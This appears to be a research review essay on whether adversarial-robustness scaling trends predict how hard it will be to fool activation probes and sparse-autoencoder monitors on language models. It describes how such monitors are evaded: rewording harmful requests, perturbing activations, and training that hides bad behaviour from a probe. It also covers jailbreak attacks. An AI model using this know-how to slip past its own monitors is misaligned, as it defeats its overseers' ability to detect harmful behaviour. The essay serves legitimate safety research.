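# Does the scaling of adversarial robustness predict how robust interpretability monitors will be?

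## What is a monitor on a model's activations, and why compare it with an image classifier?

Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it err. Researchers have studied it for more than a decade, mostly in neural networks that label images, and have measured how it changes as those networks grow. They know much less about a newer family of classifiers, the monitors that AI companies attach to large language models. An activation monitor takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text, and raises a flag when they indicate something unwanted, such as a request for help with a cyberattack.

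*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) calls the simplest of these monitors a standard tool for watching language models in real time, and Google runs some of these monitors on its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Their appeal is mostly their low cost. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user, and having a second, equally capable language model check each exchange could double the cost. Every new model needs its own monitor, and models keep getting larger, so it would help to know in advance whether a monitor on a larger model will be harder to fool. The long record of research on the adversarial robustness of image classifiers is an obvious place to look for a forecast.

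### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a classifier err without changing the true label. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda. They worked out which direction to change each pixel to increase the network's error, then changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. The network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the version of the paper's figure in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

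Words can't be changed imperceptibly, so attacks on text usually swap words and try to keep the meaning. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) took a sentence from a negative film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", and changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". A small network that classified reviews as positive or negative then switched its classification from negative to positive. On longer film reviews, the same procedure cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

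That result needs a caveat, because *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the altered texts it analysed no longer meant the same thing. If that is right, most of the texts counted as successful attacks were not adversarial examples. A test of a monitor can go wrong in the same way if the tester rewords a harmful request until it is harmless, because the monitor is then right not to flag it.

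Any claim of robustness depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker can see, what they can change and what resources they have. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Image research usually sets a numerical limit on what the attacker may change. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) lets no pixel change by more than 8/255 of its range. Real attackers don't have to stay within such limits. NIST describes attackers who cropped, masked or blurred images to try to get past a commercial detector of phishing pages.

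The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, define it as the share of initially correct decisions that an attack turns into errors. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 examples right and an attack flips 45 of those, the rate is 50%. The ten examples it got wrong from the start are excluded because they reflect inaccuracy rather than vulnerability to attack. The rate means little unless the attacker's compute is also reported, since Howe and colleagues found that it climbs smoothly as the attacker uses more. A companion measure, attack compute, is therefore used for the amount of computation an attacker needs to reach a stated success rate.

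It also matters whether the attacker can respond to the defence. A static test uses attacks collected beforehand, while in an adaptive test the attacker studies the defence and adjusts. NIST describes how researchers repeatedly published defences after weak tests and stronger attacks then broke them, including one study that got past thirteen defences.

Adversarial training is among the few defences that have lasted. The defender makes adversarial examples against the current version of the classifier, trains on them with their correct labels, makes fresh ones against the improved version, and so on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a contest between a minimum and a maximum:

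min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an input with true label y, f is the classifier, θ is its weights, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on this input with an allowed change. The defender chooses weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged (E) over the data. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed attack would work. In practice the defender can only search for the worst change, so the protection depends on how good the search is. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST notes that this kind of training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and takes much more computation.

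### How a probe reads an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token through its layers. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own result back in. The width of the vector, d, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation, h, is the value of this vector for a given token at a given layer.

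A linear probe turns the snapshot into a single number:

score = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight per dimension of the activation, and b is a constant. Developers fit both on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, without changing the monitored model. The probe flags an input when its score passes a threshold. Since the monitored model has to compute h anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. A prompt has many tokens, and probes differ in which ones they use. Wu and Wei's simplest probe reads only the last token, whereas the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues test averages the scores across all tokens.

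Take a toy model with d = 4. Let w = (1, −0.5, 0, 2), b = −1 and the threshold be 0.5. A harmful request produces the activation h = (0.6, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9). Then

score = (1 × 0.6) + (−0.5 × 0.4) + (0 × 1.5) + (2 × 0.9) − 1 = 1.2

and the probe raises a flag. A harmless request with h = (0.2, 0.8, 1.4, 0.3) scores −0.6 and passes. The third coordinate is the largest in both activations and makes no difference, because its weight is zero. The fourth matters a lot. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.5 in the harmful case, the score would drop to 0.4 and the flag would disappear. The distance from an activation to the boundary, where the score exactly equals the threshold, is the margin.

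Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose three harmful requests score 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and three harmless ones score 0.3, −0.6 and −1.0. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe catches two of the three harmful requests and flags nothing harmless. Lowering the threshold to 0 catches all three, but also flags one of the three harmless requests, so the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests flagged, is one third. This rate matters a lot in practice because almost all traffic is harmless. The averaging linear probe of Kramár and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.05% of ordinary short prompts, which would be about 10,500 false alarms on a million requests a day, and it still missed 13.7% of short attack prompts. When they set thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

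AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. The six scores above make nine such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't measure the same thing as attack success rate, because a probe can rank a fixed set of examples almost perfectly even if an attacker can shift its scores a long way.

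### Monitors built on sparse autoencoders

The individual coordinates of an activation seldom mean anything by themselves. A model seems to store more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this crowding with a 50-layer model, whose first 25 layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

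A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to undo the overlap by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training needs no labels, only a penalty for rebuilding the activation badly and another for using too many directions. For the toy activation above, an SAE with a dictionary of eight directions might return 1.5 × (0, 0, 1, 0) plus 1.0 × (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.9), with the other six at zero. If researchers have found that the second of these directions tends to appear in text about breaking into computers, an SAE monitor can put a threshold on its coefficient, here 1.0, or combine several such coefficients in a small classifier. The advantage over an ordinary probe, which has only w to inspect, is that a person can look up which direction set off the alarm.

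### Three kinds of pressure on a monitor

An activation depends on the input x and on the monitored model's weights, which I denote by θ from here on. The probe's score is then w·h(x; θ) + b, and it can be changed in three places while w and b stay fixed.

A user can change x by trying one wording after another until a harmful request goes through. The user cannot change the activations directly, may see only whether the model answered, and needs a wording that still gets the model to produce something useful. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the probe they selected missed 8.6% of plainly worded requests for help with cyberattacks and 42.5% of rewritten ones.

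A tester with access to the model's internals can do something an outside user cannot, which is to add a small vector δ directly to the activation h and check whether the flag survives. Because activations are continuous, as pixels are, the tester can search efficiently and state exactly how large a change the monitor withstood. If no change up to a certain size removes the flag, then no rewording that moves the activation by less than that will remove it either. If the tester does find a change that removes the flag, there may still be no text that produces the resulting activation. The size of δ also has to be judged against the size of the activations. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers during training, activations that had no upper limit became very large, and a change of fixed size stopped mattering.

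Training can change θ. NIST lists control of a model's parameters among the powers an attacker may have, but training can make a monitor fail even without an attacker. A developer might penalise a model during training whenever the monitor raises a flag, hoping to remove the bad behaviour, and get a model that still behaves badly but has different activations. This can happen because a model's behaviour does not determine its activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A probe with the old w would then measure the wrong direction. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact rotation, but the example proves that two models with identical behaviour can get very different scores from the same probe.

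### The analogy as an argument

The case for reading a monitor's future off the record of other classifiers is short:

1. As classifiers of images and text grew, they gained from adversarial training, yet attackers could still fool them.
2. A monitor is a classifier.
3. So monitors on larger models should gain from adversarial training too, and attackers should still be able to fool them.

Measured trends support the opening premise. Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up adversarially trained image classifiers, reached 74% accuracy under attack in 2024, and predicted a plateau near 90%. Howe and colleagues found that larger language models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more computation. They also found that the larger models were still vulnerable to attackers who used enough computation.

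A monitor is a classifier by definition, and it can also be built much like other classifiers. Howe and colleagues built theirs by taking language models, replacing the final word-predicting layer with one that outputs a class, and fine-tuning the result. A linear probe is much the same kind of final layer, but it is attached partway up the model, and everything beneath it is frozen.

Even so, the conclusion depends on premises that the short version leaves out. One is that the same thing is being scaled in both cases. A larger image classifier has more weights of its own, and adversarial training can adjust all of them. When a monitored model grows, most of the added weights are outside the monitor. For example, Wu and Wei's last-token probe has 3,584 weights on a model with 7 billion parameters. The forecast assumes that enlarging the monitored model makes the monitor more robust, just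 as enlarging a classifier makes the classifier more robust.

It also assumes that the errors have the same cause. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the panda's misclassification to linearity, which lets many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. Another explanation, which NIST mentions, is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse. Either could apply to a probe, which is linear and learns from any patterns in its training examples. If monitors fail for some other reason, a trend in image classifiers is a poor guide to how robust monitors will be.

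The two settings also differ in what the attacker can do. Most of the image results are for a white-box attacker who can adjust every pixel within a fixed limit. A user typing prompts can do far less, while a training process can change the monitored model's weights, which is not possible for an attacker in the image threat model.

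## Did image classifiers become robust as they grew?

Larger image classifiers did become more robust, but only when researchers also trained them on attacked images, and each gain took far more computation than the one before. Most of the measurements come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The attacker is white-box and can change each pixel by at most 8/255, the usual limit. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly after the attack.

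On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a network with ordinary training, included for comparison, gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right and 0.0% of attacked ones. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues built in 2017 gets 44.04% of attacked pictures right. The current leader gets 73.71% of attacked pictures right and 93.68% of unaltered ones, so attacks succeed on about 21% of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

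### Early evidence that robustness takes capacity

Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks can't learn from strong attacks. They built a tiny network for recognising handwritten digits, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small versions could learn to read ordinary digits, but those trained on strongly attacked digits gave the same answer for every picture. Larger versions learned from the attacked digits, and their loss on attacked pictures kept falling as they grew.

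The explanation is geometric. Suppose a straight line separates two groups of points. If an attacker can move each point anywhere inside a small square around it, the boundary has to separate whole squares, which may be impossible with a straight line. In that case, the classifier needs a more complicated boundary, and so more capacity.

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) found the same need for capacity in much bigger networks. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a strong attack that took 2,000 small steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. With ordinary training and ordinary photographs, the same extra depth raised accuracy by 0.5 points. Ordinary accuracy levelled off at around 200 layers, while robust accuracy was still rising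 at 638.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, were less hopeful. They adversarially trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters, took the best result at each level of training compute, and fitted a curve:

robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

FLOPs here means the number of arithmetic operations in training. The exponent is so small that ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would take a network from 60% to 61.4%.

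That slope is probably too pessimistic. The team's best network reached 60.14% when others had already reported 71%, and the team got 59.92% with a training recipe that had reached 63.58% for its inventors. The team also used at most a million synthetic images, and found that networks trained with extra images gained more from added compute.

Older RobustBench entries also suggest that data matters at least as much as size. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks with extra images. The smaller, with about 36 million parameters, scored 62.76%, and the larger, with about 266 million, scored 65.87%. A network of the larger size trained without the extra images scored 57.14%.

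### A formula for size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues put size, data and data quality into one formula. They adversarially trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on test pictures, a mixture of the losses on attacked and unaltered versions. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite training data.

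For synthetic images of perfect quality, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Ten times as many parameters would therefore cut the first term by about 42%, and ten times as many images would cut the second by about 41%, but neither would change E.

The formula accounts for picture quality using FID, a standard score that measures how far a set of synthetic pictures is from real ones, with 0 as perfect. It multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. The best image generator in the study had an FID of 1.65, which raises E from 0.48 to 0.56 and lowers B from 9.89 to about 7.5. Imperfect pictures therefore leave more loss that scaling cannot remove, and adding more of them reduces the loss less.

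To turn loss into accuracy, the team fitted a straight line to their networks' results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Setting E to 0.48 and the other two terms to zero gives 0.898, the predicted plateau near 90%. With the best generator's E of 0.56, the plateau is about 84%.

The team's record network is a good check. It has 366 million parameters, and it saw 500 million training pictures, drawn mostly from 300 million different synthetic ones. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms come to 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, for a loss of 0.695 and an accuracy of about 74%. The measured score was 73.71%. (The formula predicts accuracy under a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack, which usually gives scores about a point higher.)

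For a network ten times larger, trained on ten times as many pictures with a hundred times the compute, the formula gives about 78%, a gain of four points. That is more than Debenedetti and colleagues' curve would give for the same increase, but it's still a small gain for so much compute. By the team's count, running the ten-step attack on every training picture already makes each training step take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

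A bigger network isn't always the best use of compute. A network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59%, while an earlier record holder with 267 million parameters scored 70.69% on the same compute budget. The larger network's developers had used too much of their compute on size and too little on data.

The plateau is much less certain than the results for the networks the team trained. It comes from extending the curve far beyond those networks, which all belong to one family, the WideResNets. A second formula the team fitted gives an E of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87% on the same straight line.

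### When the attack changes the right answer

A ceiling below 100% is odd if the attack never changes what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test pictures that their record network got wrong. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled them all. The three people also labelled the unaltered originals, and their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions.

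The team accepted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show a different class. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Even the milder attack the team used in training turned one horse into something people could take for a dog.

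The network's robustness probably contributes to this. Adversarial training makes imperceptible changes less effective, so the attacker has to alter edges and textures that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adversarial images fooled people more easily when they were designed to attack a robust network.

The often-quoted figure of about a tenth comes from the human average score, which would be 90.46% on the whole test, assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly. The stricter count of 727 invalid pictures is 7.3% of the test set. Leaving them out raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

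The match between 90.46% and the formula's 90% is some evidence that invalid pictures explain the ceiling, but not proof. All three people worked on the project, and the attacker designed the pictures to fool the network, not them. The attacker would also produce different pictures against a stronger network, perhaps including more invalid ones. The finding that some of the "correct" labels are wrong looks solid, though, and it doesn't depend on the formula.

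Scaling alone won't reach even the human score any time soon. The team estimated that reaching that score would take about 10^30 FLOPs, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. That is nearly a billion times as much compute as their record network, which took a little over 10^21 FLOPs. They estimated that 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do it.

### Records since 2024

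Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow since then. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust networks on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. MeanSparse, a method that adds a filtering step, raised that network's score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

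Xie and Yuille had found a far worse case in 2019. A network they trained with a then-popular defence classified 38.1% of photographs correctly under a ten-step attack, but only 2.1% under a 2,000-step one. Small differences between robustness records therefore deserve some suspicion, at least until the new defence has survived an adaptive test.

The best CIFAR-10 result of 2025 isn't on the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% with a vision transformer, an image network built on the same basic design as a language model. The starting model scored 71.31%. A model with roughly three times as many parameters scored 72.17%, and training the smaller model for three times as long gave 72.52%. Training the larger model for five times the original length gave 74.97%.

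That is 1.3 points above the 2024 record. The formula describes only WideResNets, so a model with a different design could have scored far above its prediction, but this one scored close to it. The best score rose by about 22 points between 2017 and 2020, but by only 9 over the next five years.

ImageNet has seen larger recent gains, partly because researchers had done less with it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a giant vision transformer, trained on web-scale image data, that beat the previous record by 11.4 points. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, which they credited to larger models and more synthetic data. That score isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and current tests on it usually allow smaller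 pixel changes. But it suggests that scaling can still improve robustness quickly where the data and models have been small for the task.

The results on image classifiers support a fairly definite forecast for cases where developers train the whole classifier against the attack it will face. Robust accuracy should keep rising, though the resources required will grow much faster than the gains, towards a ceiling that depends partly on whether the attack is allowed to change an image's correct label. The results support much less of a forecast for most probes, which are small classifiers attached to a large network with ordinary training. The ordinary network on RobustBench shows that a model can be accurate on unaltered inputs and still do very badly under attack. Similarly, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that, for models that process both images and text, most of them small, extra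 computation at the time of answering improved results on unaltered inputs but not necessarily on attacked ones.

An experiment by Xie and Yuille is closer to a probe's situation. They took an ImageNet network with ordinary training, froze its filters, and retrained only its normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, on attacked photographs. The resulting network got 0% right under attack. They also froze the filters of an adversarially trained network and retrained its normalisation layers on ordinary photographs. This worked quite well, raising its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 62.3% to 73%. Robustness in these networks depended on the filters, and adjusting a small part afterwards couldn't make them robust. A probe is also a small part trained afterwards, although the users trying to get past it have far less freedom than Xie and Yuille's attacker.

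## Did language models become robust as they grew?

Some language models became more robust as they grew, but only on some tasks. Adversarial training improved robustness much more than size did, as it had for image classifiers. Most of the evidence comes from Howe and colleagues (2025). The classifiers they studied are closer to monitors than CIFAR-10 networks are, because they labeled text and, in one task, judged which of two AI responses was more harmless.

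The team tested two families of language models. Pythia has ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (7.6 million to 11.6 billion as classifiers, which have a smaller final layer). All ten were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. Qwen2.5 is newer and more capable, and the team used versions with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 labelled examples.

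Six of the seven tasks were classification tasks. In four of them, the model decides whether an email is spam (Spam), whether a film review is positive (IMDB), whether two passwords are the same (PasswordMatch), or which of two words is longer (WordLength). Before any attack, every model got more than 85% right on those four tasks. In the other two, Helpful and Harmless, the model decides in which of two conversations the assistant behaved better, and no model reached 75% on either. The seventh task, StrongREJECT, measured whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 kept refusing harmful requests under attack.

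The team used three attacks: RandomToken, a crude baseline; GCG, a strong white-box attack; and BEAST, a black-box one. Each adds a short string to the end of the text and leaves the rest unchanged. This makes for a cleaner test than the word-substitution attacks that Hauser and colleagues criticised, since a spam email with some odd words at the end is still spam. On two tasks the added text could not change the right answer, and on the others the team checked a sample by hand.

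### Size without adversarial training

Size helped a lot on IMDB, where GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, GCG did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. The other two attacks gave similar results on Pythia, with weaker effects.

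The effect of size was no more consistent in Qwen2.5, where larger models were somewhat more robust on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect this is related to Qwen2.5's training data, much of which came from larger models. Small models might have learned enough from that data to match larger ones on an easy task such as Spam, but not on a hard one.

On StrongREJECT, by contrast, robustness rose steadily with model size. But size alone probably doesn't explain the rise. Qwen's developers had already trained these models to refuse harmful requests, and the curve resembles those of the team's own classifiers after several rounds of adversarial training.

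Chance also affects robustness, sometimes more than size does. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early account of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned and attacked copies of Pythia models saved at different points in the last 3% of pretraining. The copies differed a lot in robustness, although they were nearly the same model. These differences, together with those between random seeds, could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes even that of a tenfold increase. The team's explanation is that training can end in many different solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, that only some of these hold up under attack, and that a model's size has little to do with which one it reaches.

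Each Pythia size had only one pretraining run, so the odd result on Spam could partly be luck. If monitors' robustness also depends partly on luck in pretraining, a developer who finds that a monitor is robust on one model hasn't learned much about whether a monitor will be robust on the next larger model.

### What more computation does for the attacker

The trend is much cleaner from the attacker's side. Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds that an attack succeeds:

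log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a × log₁₀(C) + b

Here p is the attack success rate, C is the attacker's computation, and a and b are fitted constants. The odds of success grow in proportion to C^a. If a were 0.5, a hundred times as much computation would multiply the odds by ten, which would raise a success rate of 10% to about 53%. With a smaller a, the attacker gains less from each extra unit of computation.

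Under GCG, *a*, the attacker's gain from each increase in computation, tended to be smaller for larger Pythia models on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless. It hardly changed with size on PasswordMatch and WordLength. Under BEAST, *a* tended to be larger for larger models on Spam.

These comparisons measure C as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. Without that adjustment, larger models would look robust merely because every attack has to run the target model many times, and running a larger model takes more computation. In Qwen2.5, for example, attackers needed about as many steps against large models as against small ones, but each step took more computation on a large model. The same problem arises when measuring the compute needed to defeat a monitor, because the attacker has to run the whole monitored model to see how the monitor responds.

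### Who gains more from adversarial training?

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. They made the attack stronger each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images.

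Adversarial training also took little compute compared with pretraining. For Pythia models on Spam, an attack that used 0.0001% of pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues have changed their account of how the benefit of adversarial training depends on model size. In 2024, using Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, they reported that larger models responded substantially better. The larger models learned faster and, after 30 rounds, levelled off at a higher robustness. In the published version, which goes up to 11.6 billion parameters, they report that large and small models benefit proportionally, so a larger model that starts out ahead stays ahead but doesn't increase its lead. But in the conclusion of the same paper,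 they write that adversarial training becomes "more and more effective" on larger models.

These statements can all be true, because "gain more" can mean different things. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a small model and 50% of the time against a large one, and adversarial training divides the odds of success by 36 in both cases. The attack's success rate falls to 20% against the small model and about 3% against the large one. The small model gained more in percentage points (70 against 47). The large model gained more in relative terms, because the success rate against it fell to about an eighteenth of its original value, while the rate against the small model fell to just under a quarter. The two models gained equally in terms of odds.

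Larger models need fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, and so fewer attacked examples, but they need more computation. If people have to write the attacks by hand, examples are scarce and a larger model makes better use of them. If a computer can generate as many attacks as the developer wants, a smaller model gives more robustness for the same amount of computation.

The claim about levelling off is harder to judge. To keep computation similar across sizes, the published study gave the largest Pythia models only 5 rounds and the smallest 60, so it can't show where the largest ones would have stopped improving. The 2024 post gave every model the same number of rounds, which meant the large models used more computation, and the small ones might have caught up if they had used as much.

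The claim that larger classifiers gain more from adversarial training is too vague to support the analogy with monitors. The best-supported version is that larger models need fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, but the experiments behind it trained the whole network, not just a probe.

### Robustness to attacks that weren't in training

A defender seldom knows which attacks to expect. Howe and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers against one attack and tested them against others.

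Robustness carried over well to attacks that differed only in strength or method. Classifiers of every size trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, and a longer-running version of GCG. Larger classifiers had no special advantage against these attacks.

Robustness transferred less easily from a weak attack to a strong one, and the findings on model size changed between versions of the study. The 2024 post reported that training on RandomToken protected only the larger models against GCG. In the published study, the smaller models benefited more, with GCG's success rate against them falling from above 95% to below 75%. The team suspects that the small models learned, roughly, to ignore strange words at the end of a text, which larger models could already do. The published study also covers much larger models, which may explain part of the reversal.

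Size helped most when the attacker could put the added string somewhere other than the end of the text. When the string was nine-tenths of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, stayed robust to this change on the Spam task but not on the harder Harmless task.

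When the string came at the very beginning of the text, no model of any size reliably stayed robust. The team ran this test with only one random seed because it takes more computation. The failure is still plausible, since a classifier that has learned to resist strings at the end of a text would not necessarily resist them at the start.

Larger models generalised better, but only to attacks fairly similar to the ones they had trained on. Howe and colleagues suggest that still larger models might generalise further, though they have no evidence for that at the sizes they tested. A monitor trained on a collection of known attacks may also fail on less similar ones, because users can change much more than the position of a string.

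### The balance between attacker and defender

More computation helps both attackers and defenders, so Howe and colleagues also asked which side benefits when both have more. For each model size, they plotted the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the computation used for adversarial training doubles the computation needed for the attack.

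Every slope was below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for instance, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the compute an attacker needs by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their compute would therefore succeed more often. For a model of fixed size, scaling up both sides equally thus favours the attacker. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method or a position that the classifier hadn't trained against.

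This is more pessimistic than the team's earlier view. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024), one of the study's authors, described a one-for-one relationship, in which doubling the attacker's costs required doubling the developer's spending on adversarial training.

More hopefully, the curves move as models grow. For a given amount of adversarial training, measured relative to pretraining compute, a larger model tends to take more compute to attack. If that continued for long enough, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending, so the final abstract by Howe and colleagues suggests that larger models might favour the defender in the long run.

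That is a long extrapolation, because the largest classifier that the team adversarially trained, at 11.6 billion parameters, is small compared with today's leading models. In his talk, Gleave said that defenders had to spend orders of magnitude more than attackers, and called the balance "very offense dominated". He doubted that size would change this much, since larger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting.

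It is also unclear what it would mean for the attacker and defender to use equal compute. The defender's figure covers all of the adversarial training, which the developer does once, while the attacker's figure covers one input. Someone who wanted to get ten thousand spam emails past a filter might have to run the attack ten thousand times, unless they found a string that worked on many emails. But someone who wants an answer to a dangerous question may need only one success, and a 2% success rate would be enough if they can keep trying.

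Adversarial training on harmful changes to a model's activations could also change the slopes. Howe and colleagues point out that searching for these changes takes less computation than searching for attacks with GCG. This kind of training is a natural option for monitors, which take activations as their input.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models can use more computation when they answer, as well as in training, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first. In early 2025 this looked like a way around the weak effect of model size on robustness. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested it on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them on any of the attacks. They contrasted it with scaling up pretraining, which had brought little robustness on its own, and cited a 2024 study by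 Ren and colleagues in which models with more pretraining compute did worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

Many of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. At a given attack strength, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes it rose first, apparently because the model needed a certain amount of reasoning to do what the attacker wanted. Longer reasoning also protected the model against instructions planted in web pages.

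One experiment resembles a direct attack on activations. The team let the attacker set the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, which an ordinary user can't do. When the team didn't limit the vectors' length, some grew to more than a thousand times the normal length, and an attacker who controlled a modest number of them almost always succeeded. Longer reasoning helped the model on almost all tasks, whether or not the team held the vectors to normal length, but it didn't stop an attacker who controlled enough of them.

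The results were worse on harmful requests, which are what many monitors look for. When an automated attacker could rephrase a request, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mostly to ambiguity. Many of the requests were for information that also has harmless uses, and once the attacker had removed the malicious intent, answering might no longer break the rules. In the terms used for image classifiers, the attack may have changed the correct label. This explanation may well be right, but a monitor's developer would still have to decide whether to flag such requests.

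Human testers needed more attempts to get o1-preview to break its content rules when it reasoned for longer. Forty testers, who didn't know how long the model was reasoning, averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between all averaged around 16, and each average rests on only 20 successful prompts, so the exact shape of the trend isn't clear.

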